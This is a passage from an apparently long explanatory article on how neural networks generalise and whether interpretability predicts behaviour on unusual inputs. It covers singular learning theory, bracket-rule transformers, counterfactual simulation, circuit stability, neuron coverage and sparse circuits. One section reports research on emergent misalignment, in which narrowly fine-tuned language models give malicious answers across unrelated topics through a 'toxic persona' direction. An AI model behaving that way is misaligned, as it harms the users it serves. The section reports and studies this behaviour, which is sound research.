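Other replies defended a link between the coefficient and simplicity in actual networks. One gave the example of a network with four hidden units trained on data from a network with three. The spare unit can duplicate another or switch off, which leaves many equivalent parameter settings and lowers the coefficient. Data from a four-unit network would not allow this freedom. Simple data therefore lead to low coefficients, at least if a small network counts as simple. Another reply called the polynomial example unrepresentative because its redundancies are the same everywhere in parameter space, whereas a neural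 network has extra ones around simple functions. Skalse agreed that low coefficients probably correspond to simple functions in neural networks, but insisted that this is an additional fact about networks that doesn't follow from the theory.

The disagreement is therefore narrower than the title of the post suggests. Skalse and Murfet both expect the theory to be most useful for explaining sudden changes during training, such as grokking. Even there it may need changes, because ordinary training isn't Bayesian inference. One commenter pointed out that networks trained on modular addition sometimes memorise without ever finding the general solution, and argued that this makes sense only if ordinary training and Bayesian inference are very different.

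### Misbehaviour that spreads after narrow fine-tuning

Language models are a harder case because nobody knows the full circuit. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on coding requests answered with insecure code. The model then gave malicious answers to unrelated questions too, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. The training data didn't require this behaviour, since a model could have learned to write insecure code without changing in any other way.

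Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, looked for the parts responsible. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on sets of 6,000 requests with bad answers, covering code and eight other subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. Every set led to broad misbehaviour on 44 test questions, while matching sets of good answers did not. They then used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents a model's internal activity as a combination of a few directions from a large set, here 2.1 million. They selected the 1,000 directions whose activity on the test questions rose most after training on bad answers.

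To find out which of the 1,000 directions mattered, the researchers added each one to the original model's activity and measured how often the model misbehaved, while keeping incoherent answers to at most 10 per cent. They then selected the ten that controlled misbehaviour most strongly. The strongest responds to quotations from morally dubious characters, and Wang and colleagues call it the "toxic persona" direction. Adding it made the original GPT-4o misbehave, and subtracting it made the misaligned models behave better. The change in its activity also perfectly separated the misaligned models in the study from the others. Its activity rose noticeably when only 5 per cent of the training data were bad, even though the model still showed no misbehaviour on the test questions.

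Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar directions in four open-weight models. Adding a single direction made models misbehave in up to 62 per cent of answers, and the same kind of intervention returned misaligned models to nearly their original rates of misbehaviour. Vetter and colleagues also searched a million web documents for text linked to these directions and found many stories about villains and domination.

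These experiments identify directions that carry the broad behaviour, but they don't explain why training strengthens those directions when a narrower change would also fit the data. Wang and colleagues suggest that the model learned various characters from its original training text. Strengthening a malicious one makes bad advice on any subject more likely, so it lowers the training loss. They also produced broad misbehaviour through reinforcement learning, in which the model received only a score for each answer and never saw an example of a bad one. Although they were looking for parts, they draw a complexity argument from this result. A score carries much less information than a written answer, so they infer that broad misbehaviour is "easy to specify".

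The efficiency theory of grokking suggests one way that a solution affecting more behaviour can require a smaller change to the network. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a fine-tuned model can give bad medical advice by adding a fixed amount of the toxic direction. To do so on every prompt, it can use a signal that is always present. If that signal has a strength of 1, a weight of 1 is enough. To do so only on medical questions, it needs a signal specific to medicine. If that signal has a strength of 0.5, the weight has to be 2. Weight decay would then favour the broad solution.

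Some evidence suggests that training favours the broad solution. Soligo and colleagues (2026) argue that broad misbehaviour is easier to induce than misbehaviour confined to one task. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried to steer training towards a narrower solution by varying the learning schedule. They found no strong run that behaved better on other subjects while reaching a similar or lower training loss. This result fits the idea that the broad solution is simpler, but other training methods might still find a narrow one.

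Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) pose a more serious challenge to the explanation based on a shared direction. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, they argue that the spread of misbehaviour depends on how similar a prompt is to the training data. They fine-tuned six models on up to four harmful datasets each, making 12 combinations, and tested them on 822 prompts that a model could plausibly answer in a harmful way. For each prompt, they measured how far the original model's internal activity was from its average activity on the training prompts. The fine-tuned models' answers tended to be more harmful when the prompt was closer, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and harmfulness, compared with −0.07 for the original models.

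That correlation probably overstates how well distance predicts individual answers. Li and colleagues averaged the scores within groups of up to 20 prompts of similar distance, which removes much of the noise, and reported each model's best layer. In three of the four datasets (all but insecure code), open-ended prompts also tended to be closer to the training data, so distance may partly reflect how much freedom a prompt gives the model.

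Their other experiments are better evidence against a single shared direction. Rewriting advice as code or code as advice, with the same content, reduced misbehaviour by 52.5 per cent on average. In one model, the directions extracted after training on bad medical and bad financial advice were very similar (cosine similarity 0.77, where 1 means identical), but the medical and insecure-code directions were unrelated (−0.04). Removing the insecure-code direction from the model trained on bad medical advice made its behaviour worse.

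Here the explanations do make competing predictions. If one direction caused misbehaviour in every case, removing it should reduce misbehaviour whatever the training data. Wang and colleagues found ten directions and reported that different datasets activated different combinations of them, with insecure code the most unusual. Their results are compatible with the weaker claim that particular directions can control a given model's misbehaviour, even if the directions found after one kind of training don't transfer to another.

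Measurement problems make it harder to choose between the explanations. Wang and colleagues reported that 35 training steps on correct answers almost completely reversed the misbehaviour. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found a similarly fast recovery in its own experiments, but traced most of it to differences in the length of the training answers. Once the researchers evened out the lengths, models could go through repeated cycles of misbehaviour and recovery. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) cites evidence that the measured rate of misbehaviour changes considerably when a different judge scores the same answers, and that the usual score doesn't separate malice from a general loss of ability. According to the same paper, it is still an open question why narrow training generalises so broadly.

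## Does knowing the parts predict behaviour on unusual inputs?

Most generalisation bounds assume that new data come from the training distribution, so they can't distinguish between two networks that have the same test accuracy but treat unusual inputs differently. The theorem of Aaronson, Lee and Li is an exception, but it covers only some kinds of change in the distribution. Someone who knows what a network's parts do might be able to go further and predict how it will respond to untested inputs.

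### Two rules that fit the same data

*Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (Li, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) tests this idea on 270 small transformers. Each one reads a string of up to 40 round brackets and labels it true or false. Two rules fit the training data equally well:

- **Equal count.** A string is true if it has as many closing brackets as opening ones.
- **Nesting.** A string is true if, in addition, the closing brackets never outnumber the opening ones at any point, reading from the left.

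The training set contained only strings that satisfy both rules, such as `(())`, or neither, such as `(()(`. The unusual strings satisfy only the first rule. For example, `())(` has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, but its first three brackets include two closing brackets and only one opening bracket.

Every model labelled at least 99 per cent of ordinary held-out strings correctly. On 1,000 unusual strings, however, 66 models labelled every string "true", as the equal-count rule requires, and 28 labelled at least 90 per cent "false", as the nesting rule requires. Another 18 used a cruder rule and labelled a string "true" whenever its first bracket was an opening one. The rest were in between.

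The 18 models with the cruder rule can't have been using it on ordinary strings, because the rule gets half of the false ones wrong. All 18 had a single layer and no weight decay. Li and colleagues suspect that the rule is left over from an early stage of training, and that the models later learned to suppress it on ordinary strings but not on unusual ones. If so, a mechanism with no visible effect on test accuracy can determine what a network does outside its training distribution.

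These results are hard to reconcile with a simple version of the complexity view, in which training picks the simpler rule. Weight decay pushed two-layer models towards the nesting rule, but it pushed one-layer and three-layer models towards the equal-count rule. If simplicity explains this, then which rule is simpler must depend on the architecture. Changing only the random starting weights, or only the order of the training data, could also move a model's score on the unusual strings by more than 90 percentage points. No measure based only on the architecture and training settings could predict such a difference.

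### Attention heads that reveal the rule

Li and colleagues then tried to tell which rule a model had learned by looking inside it while it processed ordinary strings. They examined how much attention each head paid to each bracket just before the model gave its answer. Let $o(j)$ and $c(j)$ be the numbers of opening and closing brackets up to position $j$. A position violates the nesting rule if $o(j) < c(j)$. A head tracks violations on a string if there is some threshold $t$ such that

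$$a(j) \ge t \quad\text{exactly when}\quad o(j) < c(j)$$

where $a(j)$ is the attention paid to position $j$. A head that does the reverse, paying more attention to all the positions without a violation, also counts. The researchers called a head hierarchical if it tracked violations on at least 80 per cent of the ordinary strings that contained both kinds of position.

Most of these heads were one of two types. A violation-detecting head always attends more to the violations. A sign-matching head attends to positions that have the same status as the last position, whether that is a violation or not. In `())(`, the last position is not a violation, so a sign-matching head attends to the first, second and fourth brackets, while a violation-detecting head attends to the third.

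None of the one-layer models had a hierarchical head or learned the nesting rule. Among the 180 models with two or three layers, 96 per cent of those with a hierarchical head followed the nesting rule on most of the unusual strings. However, 32 per cent of the models that mostly followed the rule had no such head.

A stricter test is to predict the behaviour of models that played no part in developing the predictor. The scores below are the probability that a predictor ranks a randomly chosen nesting model above a randomly chosen model of another kind, so guessing would score 0.5. This measure is known as AUC-ROC. In the last column, the held-out models had a combination of depth and weight decay that the predictor had never encountered:

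| Information used | Random held-out models | Unfamiliar training settings |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the model has a hierarchical head | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| General attention statistics | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Depth, width and weight decay | 0.95 | 0.54 |

For familiar settings, how the network had been trained was a better predictor than anything inside it. The heads were useful when the settings were new, which is when a prediction is most valuable. But the general statistics, which are simple summaries such as the largest attention weight and involve no idea of nesting, did slightly better than the heads in both columns. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that a network's internal activity on ordinary inputs contains information about its behaviour on unusual ones, but weaker evidence that using this information requires understanding the parts.

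### A part can predict a behaviour without producing it

If hierarchical heads carried out the nesting rule, disabling them should make a model follow the rule less often. Li and colleagues tested this by forcing every head to spread its attention evenly over all the preceding positions. Models with violation-detecting heads then followed the rule less often, but models with sign-matching heads followed it more often, even though both kinds of head were about equally associated with the rule. Disabling one head at a time or replacing each head's attention with its average pattern had weaker effects in the same directions.

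The surprising result concerns heads that still match signs on the unusual strings, not every head that served as a predictor. For this comparison, the researchers classified heads by their behaviour on the unusual strings, where a quarter of the heads that matched signs on ordinary strings switched to favouring violations. When they classified heads by their behaviour on ordinary strings instead, ablation tended to reduce rule-following for both types.

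Even with that qualification, the experiment shows that a head can predict how a model generalises without causing it to generalise that way. Models that learn the nesting rule tend to develop sign-matching heads, so finding one is good evidence that a model has learned the rule. But the head itself can work against the rule. Li and colleagues suggest that such heads are a by-product of learning to nest, or that they malfunction on unusual strings. In either case, the head predicts how the model generalises because both result from the same training.

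The experiment also raises doubts about ablation on ordinary data. Evening out the attention reduced accuracy on ordinary strings by only 0.6 per cent on average, so a researcher who ablated these heads and tested only on such strings would have concluded that they hardly mattered. But the effects on unusual strings were large, and their correlation with the effects on ordinary strings was 0.24 across models. This may be because backup mechanisms make up for the loss on ordinary strings but fail on unusual ones.

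A second experiment used 79 small language models that turn statements into questions. Given "My dog who doesn't sing does dance", a model that moves the main verb's auxiliary to the front produces "Does my dog who doesn't sing dance?", while a model that moves the first auxiliary produces "Doesn't my dog who sing does dance?" Both rules gave the same question for every training sentence. Li and colleagues looked for attention heads that attended strongly to the main verb's auxiliary in ordinary sentences. Of the models with such a head, 76 per cent mostly moved that auxiliary when the two rules gave different questions.

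The reported numbers imply that about 67 per cent of all 79 models followed the rule, so finding the head raised the odds only modestly. In ordinary sentences the main auxiliary is also the first one, so it is not obvious why attending to it should favour either rule. Ablating these heads had almost no effect on either kind of sentence. Li and colleagues therefore describe the reversal in the bracket models as proof that such cases exist, not as a general law.

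### Checking whether a known mechanism is at work

Huang and colleagues instead tried to predict whether an individual answer from a language model is correct. They mainly studied Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open model with eight billion parameters, on five tasks whose mechanisms earlier research had at least partly worked out.

Their best method, counterfactual simulation, checks whether the model is using that mechanism on a new input. In one of the tasks, the model has to name the person who appears only once in a prompt. To do so, it works out whether that name came first or second, and researchers can locate the directions that hold this position using distributed alignment search. The check then works as follows:

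1. Give the model a new prompt, such as "Then, Tom and Anna were working at the library. Tom decided to give a book to". Suppose that it answers "Anna", the second name.
2. Take a prompt that the model is known to answer correctly, such as one in which Mary and John are working and John gives something away. The right answer is "Mary", the first name.
3. Run the model on the second prompt, but replace the directions that hold the position with their values from the first prompt.
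4. If the model really had worked out "second" for Tom and Anna, it should now answer "John".
5. Repeat this with many other prompts that the model answers correctly. The more often the swap works, the more likely it is that "Anna" was right.

The reasoning is that a model is more likely to be wrong when it doesn't solve a task in its usual way. But if the expected position comes from the model's own answer, a model that clearly computes the wrong position will still pass the check.

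To create changed conditions, Huang and colleagues altered details that shouldn't affect the answer, for example by adding typing errors or writing the names in Chinese. They compared their method with the model's confidence in its answer and with a probe, a simple classifier trained to recognise correct answers from the model's internal state at the end of the prompt. These are AUC-ROC scores for the best version of each method:

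| Task and condition | Confidence | Probe | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is a price within a range? Ordinary prompts | 0.80 | 0.96 | 0.91 |
| The same, with a different currency sign | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.86 |
| Which name appears once? Ordinary prompts | 0.94 | 0.82 | 1.00 |
| The same, with Chinese names | 0.77 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Which country is a city in? Ordinary prompts | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
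| The same, with examples only from Suriname | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.93 |

The probe was the best of the three on ordinary questions about prices, but it did little better than guessing when the questions used a new currency sign. The performance of counterfactual simulation fell much less. It came first in eight of the ten changed conditions, two for each of the five tasks, and raised the average score by 13.84 per cent over earlier methods.

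Training a probe on the features with a known causal role helped less consistently. With the new currency sign, such a probe scored 0.69, only slightly above the ordinary probe's 0.63. Most of the improvement on that task came from testing whether the relevant variable still controlled the answer, rather than from knowing where the model stores it.

The method works best when researchers understand the task well. On a broad set of multiple-choice exam questions, they know how the model selects the letter of its answer but not how it solves problems in algebra or law. On ordinary questions from this set, the model's confidence predicted correctness slightly better than the method did (0.81 against 0.79). Some features in early layers had strong causal effects but predicted correctness poorly. Huang and colleagues suggest that the model computes these features easily whether or not it answers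 correctly.

The apparent conflict between these results and those from the bracket models arises because the two groups were predicting different things. Here, causal features were the most reliable guide to behaviour under changed conditions, whereas in the bracket models a head could predict a rule while working against it. Li and colleagues used only ordinary inputs to predict how a whole model would treat a class of inputs it had not yet received. Huang and colleagues run the model on the changed input and examine its internal state before judging the answer, so their method can flag an input but can't identify in advance which inputs will cause trouble.

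The kinds of input also differ. The bracket strings were impossible under the training distribution, and the training data did not determine how to treat them. Typing errors and Chinese names almost certainly occur in a language model's training text. Huang and colleagues define a changed condition in terms of the task's mechanism, partly because the training data are often unavailable. Their results show that a known mechanism predicts behaviour well when the same mechanism ought to apply, but do not show how well it predicts behaviour when the training data fit several mechanisms.

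### Comparing circuits across versions of a task

Another possible warning sign is that a model uses different circuits for versions of a task that call for the same method. Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, measures this by giving every edge in the network a score instead of sorting edges into those inside and outside a circuit. The score of edge $e$ is

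$$c(e) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[L(M_{\{e\}}(x),\,y) - L(M(x),\,y)\bigr]$$

where $L$ measures performance on input $x$ with correct answer $y$, $M$ is the full model and $M_{\{e\}}$ is the model without that edge. Sun calculates these scores separately for each version of the task and then finds the rank correlation between them. A model is stable if the correlation is high on average, meaning that the same edges matter most each time.

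One test used addition problems and Gemma 2 2B, a model with about 79,000 edges. Sun divided the problems into 64 types by the number of digits in each number, from one to eight. Types with a correlation of at least 0.6 formed about five groups. Problems with the longer number first were in a different group from those with the longer number second, even though the order doesn't affect the sum. Reversing the order also changed the model's accuracy, in some cases by more than 20 percentage points.

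The second test gave true-or-false expressions to a model called phi-1.5. Brackets make no difference to an expression such as "not (True)", but the model used significantly different circuits for expressions with and without them, and adding brackets reduced its accuracy by 40 per cent. In longer expressions brackets can matter. For example, "(not True) and False" is false but "not (True and False)" is true. The model also used different circuits for these longer expressions, but its accuracy stayed about the same. So a change of circuit is a bad sign only if the task calls for the same method, and someone has to know beforehand whether it does.

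Stability is of limited use for predicting failures, because calculating the scores for a type of problem requires examples of that type with their correct answers, and anyone who has those can measure the model's accuracy directly. Stability is more useful for explaining why accuracy drops, but the evidence is correlational, and Sun acknowledges that the tests cover few tasks and models. In a third test, prompting two larger models to reason step by step made them more accurate and more stable on questions about sport. That fits the theory, but it doesn't show that stability caused the improvement in accuracy.

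### Searching for failures by activating every neuron

Software engineers began using a network's internal activity to look for inputs that make it fail well before anyone could describe many circuits. For ordinary software, they often measure code coverage, the share of the program's lines that the tests run, because a test can't reveal a fault in a line it never runs. In *DeepXplore*, Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017) pointed out that code coverage is useless for a neural network, since a single input usually runs all the code. They proposed neuron coverage instead, the share of neurons whose output exceeds a set threshold for at least one test input. In most of the systems they tested, a single random input activated fewer than 10 per cent of the neurons.

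DeepXplore starts with several networks trained for the same job and an input on which they agree. It then adjusts the input by gradient ascent, both to make one network disagree with the others and to activate neurons that no earlier test had activated. A disagreement suggests that at least one network is wrong, so nobody has to label the new input by hand. The method found thousands of errors in 15 networks, averaging about one per second for each network. In one case, a self-driving system steered correctly when shown a photograph of a road but turned towards the guardrail when shown a slightly darker version. Retraining on such inputs improved accuracy by up to 3 per cent.

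These successes don't show that coverage was responsible, because the search also targeted disagreements directly. Pei and colleagues noted that high coverage alone may not produce many errors. Their main example was an imagined network that mistakes a face with a red nose for a car, because images that activate both a "nose" neuron and a "red" neuron are rare. But neuron coverage counts each neuron separately, so a test set with one red car and one ordinary face would cover both neurons without testing the combination. Units that respond to several unrelated features make this worse, since activating such a unit once tests only one of its roles.

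Later studies mostly found that coverage was a poor guide to faults. *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) reports a weak negative correlation (−0.16 to −0.29) between neuron coverage and one measure of robustness. *Revisiting Deep Neural Network Test Coverage from the Test Effectiveness Perspective* (2020) examined whether test sets with higher coverage contained more adversarial inputs, which are altered to fool the network. None of five coverage measures had even a moderate positive correlation, and a newer, more elaborate measure had a correlation of −0.54. *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (2021) concludes that significant correlations between coverage and faults are rare.

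Some evidence points the other way. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks*, re-examined an earlier finding that coverage-driven searches uncover fewer defects than searches that follow the gradient. They found that retraining a network on inputs from a gradient search did not repair the defects that a coverage-driven search had uncovered, so the two methods may find different kinds of fault. *Path Analysis for Effective Fault Localization in Deep Neural Networks* (2023) identifies pathways that seem critical to a network's faults and reports that tests covering more of them fail more often.

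Researchers still disagree about newer measures, and *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* (2026) critically reviews one that works layer by layer. But the original idea, that activating more neurons will expose more faults, has little support. Studies that first identify which parts of the network matter have produced more promising results.

### Building an input that ought to fail

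Researchers can use a known circuit to predict a particular mistake, then test that prediction on the whole model. The clearest example comes from *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025). They trained small transformers at OpenAI on Python code while forcing most weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. The circuits for simple tasks were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with the same training loss.

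One task was to decide whether a list should end with one closing square bracket or two. The answer depends on whether the list is inside another list. The circuit solves this in three steps:

1. It detects each opening square bracket.
2. An attention head averages this signal over all the tokens so far.
3. A second head checks whether the average is above a threshold. If so, the model writes two closing brackets.

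The second step is a shortcut because the right answer depends on the number of unclosed brackets, not their average. Suppose the threshold is 0.075. After 20 tokens, a simple list with one opening bracket has an average of 0.05 and a nested list with two has an average of 0.10, so the circuit gets both right. But if the nested list grows to 40 tokens, its average falls to 0.05 and the circuit treats it as a simple list. A stray opening bracket in a comment before a simple list can cause the opposite error. If the comment and list total 20 tokens, the average rises to 0.10 and the circuit should write one closing bracket too many.

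Gao and colleagues confirmed both predictions on the complete model, not just the extracted circuit. The numbers above are illustrative, but the model did fail on long nested lists, and its failures tracked the strength of the averaged signal. Ordinary dense models of similar ability also failed on the long lists, so the shortcut probably isn't specific to sparse training.

Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, did something similar with a much larger model, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. They studied how it predicts line breaks in fixed-width text. The model receives tokens, not individual letters, so it has to track how many characters each line contains. In one prompt, the current line has 42 characters and the limit is 50. The next word should be "aluminum", but adding a space and that word would bring the line to 51 characters, so the model should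 start a new line.

The model represents the character count as a position along a curve in a six-dimensional part of its internal state. Some attention heads measure the length of a line by attending from one line break to the previous one. When the researchers replaced the stored count with the average state for a different count, the model's prediction about the line break changed accordingly. Removing the six dimensions had a large effect only where the next token was a line break.

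To find an input that would disrupt this mechanism, Gurnee and colleagues looked at what the same heads do in other kinds of text. In records of changes to computer code, the heads sometimes attend to the symbol "@@", which marks a place where the count might need to restart. They put "@@" into the prompt about aluminium without changing the length of the line. The heads attended to it, and the model no longer predicted the line break as it had before.

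To test whether any odd pair of characters would have the same effect, the researchers tried 180 pairs in the same positions. Most lowered the probability of a line break only moderately, and a line break usually remained the most likely prediction. The few pairs that lowered it sharply were mostly symbols used in code, and pairs that distracted the heads more tended to lower it more. This is good evidence that the heads explain the failure, although the experiment relies heavily on a single prompt.

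Neither prediction could have come from a complexity measure. A bound might limit how often a model makes mistakes on ordinary text, but it could not identify "@@" as a likely cause of one. Unlike the predictions of Li and colleagues, these also concern causes, because the researchers explained how the input would disturb the mechanism and then observed the disturbance. However, a few well-chosen successes don't show how often such predictions would be right, or how many other failures researchers would miss by studying the same circuits.

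### From small models to large ones

In small models, researchers have predicted which rule a network will apply to a whole class of inputs before it receives any of them. The bracket models had between 53,000 and 153,000 parameters, and those trained to form questions had about 19 million. Li and colleagues could learn which heads went with which rule because they had trained hundreds of networks and already knew the possible rules. A developer with one large model has neither advantage. Li and colleagues also expect single heads to play a less distinct role as models grow.

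Sparse training makes complete circuits easier to read, but Gao and colleagues estimate that their sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of the same ability. They have also had difficulty keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial share of the non-zero weights can be explained individually, far more than in dense models. That would be the most literal case of identifiable parameters, but it applies to networks that researchers have trained to be easy to read.

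A sparse model may help to interpret an ordinary, dense one. Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside a small dense model, with connections that translate the internal state of one into that of the other. Part of the sparse model records which kind of quotation mark opened a piece of text. When they changed that part and translated the change to the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to close the text with the other kind. They describe these results as preliminary.

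In large models, the successful predictions concern single answers or single behaviours whose mechanism researchers already understood. Huang and colleagues also tried counterfactual simulation on a Llama 2 model with 13 billion parameters. It scored 0.88 when the question was which country a city is in, compared with 0.65 for the model's confidence. But they used only ordinary prompts, and the method needed too much computation for them to run it on a model with 70 billion parameters.

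*AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition that tests this kind of prediction on harder problems. Participants receive a mathematical olympiad problem, a model that solves it and a type of change to the problem, such as different numbers. They must predict whether the model will still answer most of the changed versions correctly. The plan was to use 30 unpublished test problems and at least eight of the best models from an earlier olympiad contest, with the final ranking due on 1 December 2026.

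The organisers' first attempts, on a model with eight billion parameters, show that the task is hard. A probe of the model's internal state was right 58 per cent of the time, and a method based on the model's uncertainty while it reasoned was right 69 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Both figures varied by seven to ten points between parts of the data. Participants may use any signal, including output probabilities, so a participant could win without finding the parts responsible for robust reasoning.
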